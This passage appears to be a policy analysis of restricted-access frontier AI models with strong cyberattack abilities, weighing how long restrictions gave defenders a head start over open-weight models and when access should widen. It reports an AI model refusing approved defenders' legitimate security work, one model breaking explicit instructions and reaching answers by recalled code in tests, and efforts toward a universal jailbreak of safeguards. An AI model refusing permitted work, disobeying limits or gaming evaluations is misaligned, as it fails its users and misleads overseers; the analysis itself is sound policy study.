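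### How much time the restriction gained

Restricting a model gives defenders a head start that lasts until attackers can get a similar ability without effective safeguards. For Mythos Preview, it began on 7 April 2026, and the most obvious end point is the release of a comparable open-weight model.

In July, AISI estimated how far such models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test:

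- Models attempted 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or analysing a compiled program, with five tries at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older than it.
- Models attacked simulated networks. One, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model released just under seven months before it.

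AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In an assessment that month, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. Adding 4 to 7 months to 7 April gives a date between early August and early November 2026.

Later estimates for GLM-5.3 give a similar range. NIST put the model about four months behind leading American models, according to the Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry estimated a longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a combined index from the research organisation Epoch AI.

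| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag | When an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | August 2026 |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | September 2026 |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | Early November 2026 |
| NIST | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months | August 2026 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | October to November 2026 |

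#### Whether open-weight models have caught up

Open-weight models had not caught up by July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before its planned open-weight release (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 never got an exploit to run its own code in the 41 ExploitBench tasks, whereas the most capable models did so in 20 on average. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

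GLM-5.3 came much closer. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive licence. If the release came exactly two weeks after the announcement, it was 143 days, or just under five months, after Mythos Preview.

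In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. That difference could easily be chance. On another Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 per cent of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Fasano and colleagues concluded that models with Mythos Preview's abilities "have now arrived" in attackers' hands.

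Other results make that conclusion less certain. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. In a separate test of finding planted flaws, Irregular found that code recalled from memory contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it reviewed. A model that remembers the original code can spot the change, but this won't help it find a flaw that nobody has seen before. Closed models also rely on recalled code, which may distort their scores too.

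Epoch's estimate also conflicts with Anthropic's conclusion. If Epoch's lag of 6 to 7 months is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matched the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both findings can be right if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at writing browser exploits and weaker at other parts of an attack. Developers should still plan around the shorter lag, because an attacker can choose the tasks the open model does best.

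#### Limits of the calculation

AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps in ability it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Applying its lag to Mythos Preview assumes that they would. AISI's simulated networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so models with equal scores there may not do equally well against a real company. However, AISI thought it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

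The restriction also didn't give defenders the full 143-day head start over every attacker. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 widely available with safeguards, so an attacker who could get past them had a strong model well before GLM-5.3 appeared. A government with its own AI laboratory or a stolen model might not have had to wait either. The head start over these attackers was shorter, and neither company can measure it.

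Defenders gain more if they install fixes quickly. If a Glasswing partner found a flaw in April and the maintainer released a patch in June, a clinic that installed it in July was protected before GLM-5.3 became available, but one that waited until October was not. In April, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted more attacks on known flaws that organisations had failed to patch. Anthropic's tests suggest these attacks could become cheap. Kumari reports that a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned two published flaws into a working exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing.

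Very short head starts help much less than longer ones. Approved customers got GPT-5.6 Sol 13 days before the public, and Z.ai's partners got GLM-5.3 about two weeks early. That is long enough to find flaws and perhaps fix the worst ones, but many organisations take longer to install an update.

None of this applies to biology, because AISI said its results don't support conclusions about other abilities. In biology, the time gained by restricting access is useful only if governments use it for protections that take longer to put in place, such as vaccines and better screening of DNA orders.

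### Legitimate work refused

The available figures on refused work mostly count how often a safeguard intervenes. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, under 5 per cent of sessions, doesn't separate an attacker asking for malware from a biologist asking about her own research. A developer could estimate what share of blocks are mistaken by having specialists read a random sample of blocked requests from users who had agreed to such a review.

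OpenAI has more specific evidence on the work it refuses to approved defenders. ETV Bharat reports that on a test called RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused all of them. Some of these refusals were intentional, because OpenAI keeps advanced exploit work for Red. But a defender with Blue access who needs to know whether an attacker could exploit a flaw remotely gets no help from Astra.

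Safeguards can get stronger without causing more mistaken refusals. OpenAI reported that, across a general set of conversations, Astra was safer than Sol with harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. But Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged Astra's cybersecurity limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

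When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it said that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, not just a few closed-model companies, according to the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen. This argument is much like the security researchers' complaint that Blue leaves them behind attackers with open-weight models.

The complaint is partly right. Attackers can now download a model that writes browser exploits about as well as Mythos Preview did, and they may not need much money to run it. One attempt at The Last Ones cost AISI an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6. But defenders can download the same models, so they fall behind attackers only if something stops them from using those models. Blue's limits still deny defenders the advantage that selective access was meant to give them.

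Users often have reasons not to choose GLM-5.3. A bank or government agency may forbid its staff to run Chinese models. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly broke an explicit instruction in Irregular's tests, and Irregular advised organisations to check how reliably it follows limits before giving it more freedom. For example, a penetration tester whose contract covers one server has good reason to want a model that stays on that server.

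### When to widen, narrow or end a restriction

Developers should widen access when the next group of users would fix things that the current group can't, and when the added risk is small. To judge the risk, a developer needs independent testers who have had enough time to attack the safeguards, and a record of misuse by the current group. A way around the safeguards shouldn't prevent a wider release if it gives attackers only what they can already download.

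A developer should narrow access when a bypass or a stolen account gives someone substantially more help than the alternatives would. It can close access to a model on its own servers within hours, so it can widen access in small steps and reverse any step that goes badly. Where it can, it should restrict only the affected ability or tier, so that a flaw in a cybersecurity classifier, for example, doesn't cut off biologists.

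A restriction on a cybersecurity ability should end when a model without safeguards can do the same work at a similar cost. After that, the restriction blocks honest people and barely slows attackers. Defenders may still need time to install fixes, but the restriction can no longer give them that time. Before that point, approved defenders should get at least the abilities that anyone can download, since withholding those gives attackers an advantage without protecting anybody.

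Before developers run the tests, they should publish the results that would trigger each change in access. Otherwise a company under pressure to sell can decide afterwards that whatever it found was good enough, and a cautious one can keep a restriction without having to defend it.

#### Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April, Anthropic said it hoped to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. Nine weeks later, it decided that it had them. Announcing the condition in advance was good practice, but "reliably" is vague, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the condition.

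The decision depended entirely on the safeguards, because no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by June. The bug bounty and other outside tests were good evidence for the safeguards, but AISI had completed only a brief first round of testing and was already making progress towards a universal jailbreak. A few more weeks of AISI testing would have cost Anthropic some sales but given a much better idea of how hard the safeguards were to beat. In Anthropic's defence, it could monitor traffic and change the classifiers quickly.

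Fable 5 also widened access less than it seemed to, because it gave the public the model's general abilities but not the restricted cybersecurity ones. Defenders gained those separately, when Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June and opened applications for Mythos models in October. The October change came about five weeks after GLM-5.3's weights became available. Whether or not that was Anthropic's reason, the timing was good, because many defenders now faced attackers with a comparable tool.

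#### Astra's testers and the wider tiers

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of Daybreak organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and API developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). For advanced cybersecurity work, OpenAI planned to extend access from the alpha testers to Daybreak Blue users, but it didn't state what the testers had to find first.

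Leon reports that by November, security teams could apply for early access to Astra through Blue, but they still needed Red approval to get reduced refusals. OpenAI was also opening the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer and planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber from selected Red customers to all of them.

Keeping Astra's strongest abilities restricted is easy to justify, because Astra is still far ahead of the best open-weight model. In Irregular's testing, Astra succeeded in nine of ten scenarios and the open-weight model in three of 13. The two models took different tests, but the gap is too big to dismiss. It also makes sense to open older permissive models more widely as newer ones arrive, since open-weight developers will match the older ones first.

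The limits on Blue are harder to justify, because its users have passed OpenAI's vetting and Astra still refuses them the kind of exploit work that GLM-5.3 will attempt for anyone. OpenAI could give Blue users help up to the level of the best open-weight model and reserve anything beyond that for Red, although separating the two levels would be difficult because the same weights provide both.

OpenAI also has limited time to give defenders a head start by widening access. If open-weight models remain 4 to 7 months behind, one will match Astra between January and April 2027. Finding vulnerabilities, fixing them and installing the fixes takes months, so defenders who get access only then will start at the same time as the attackers.
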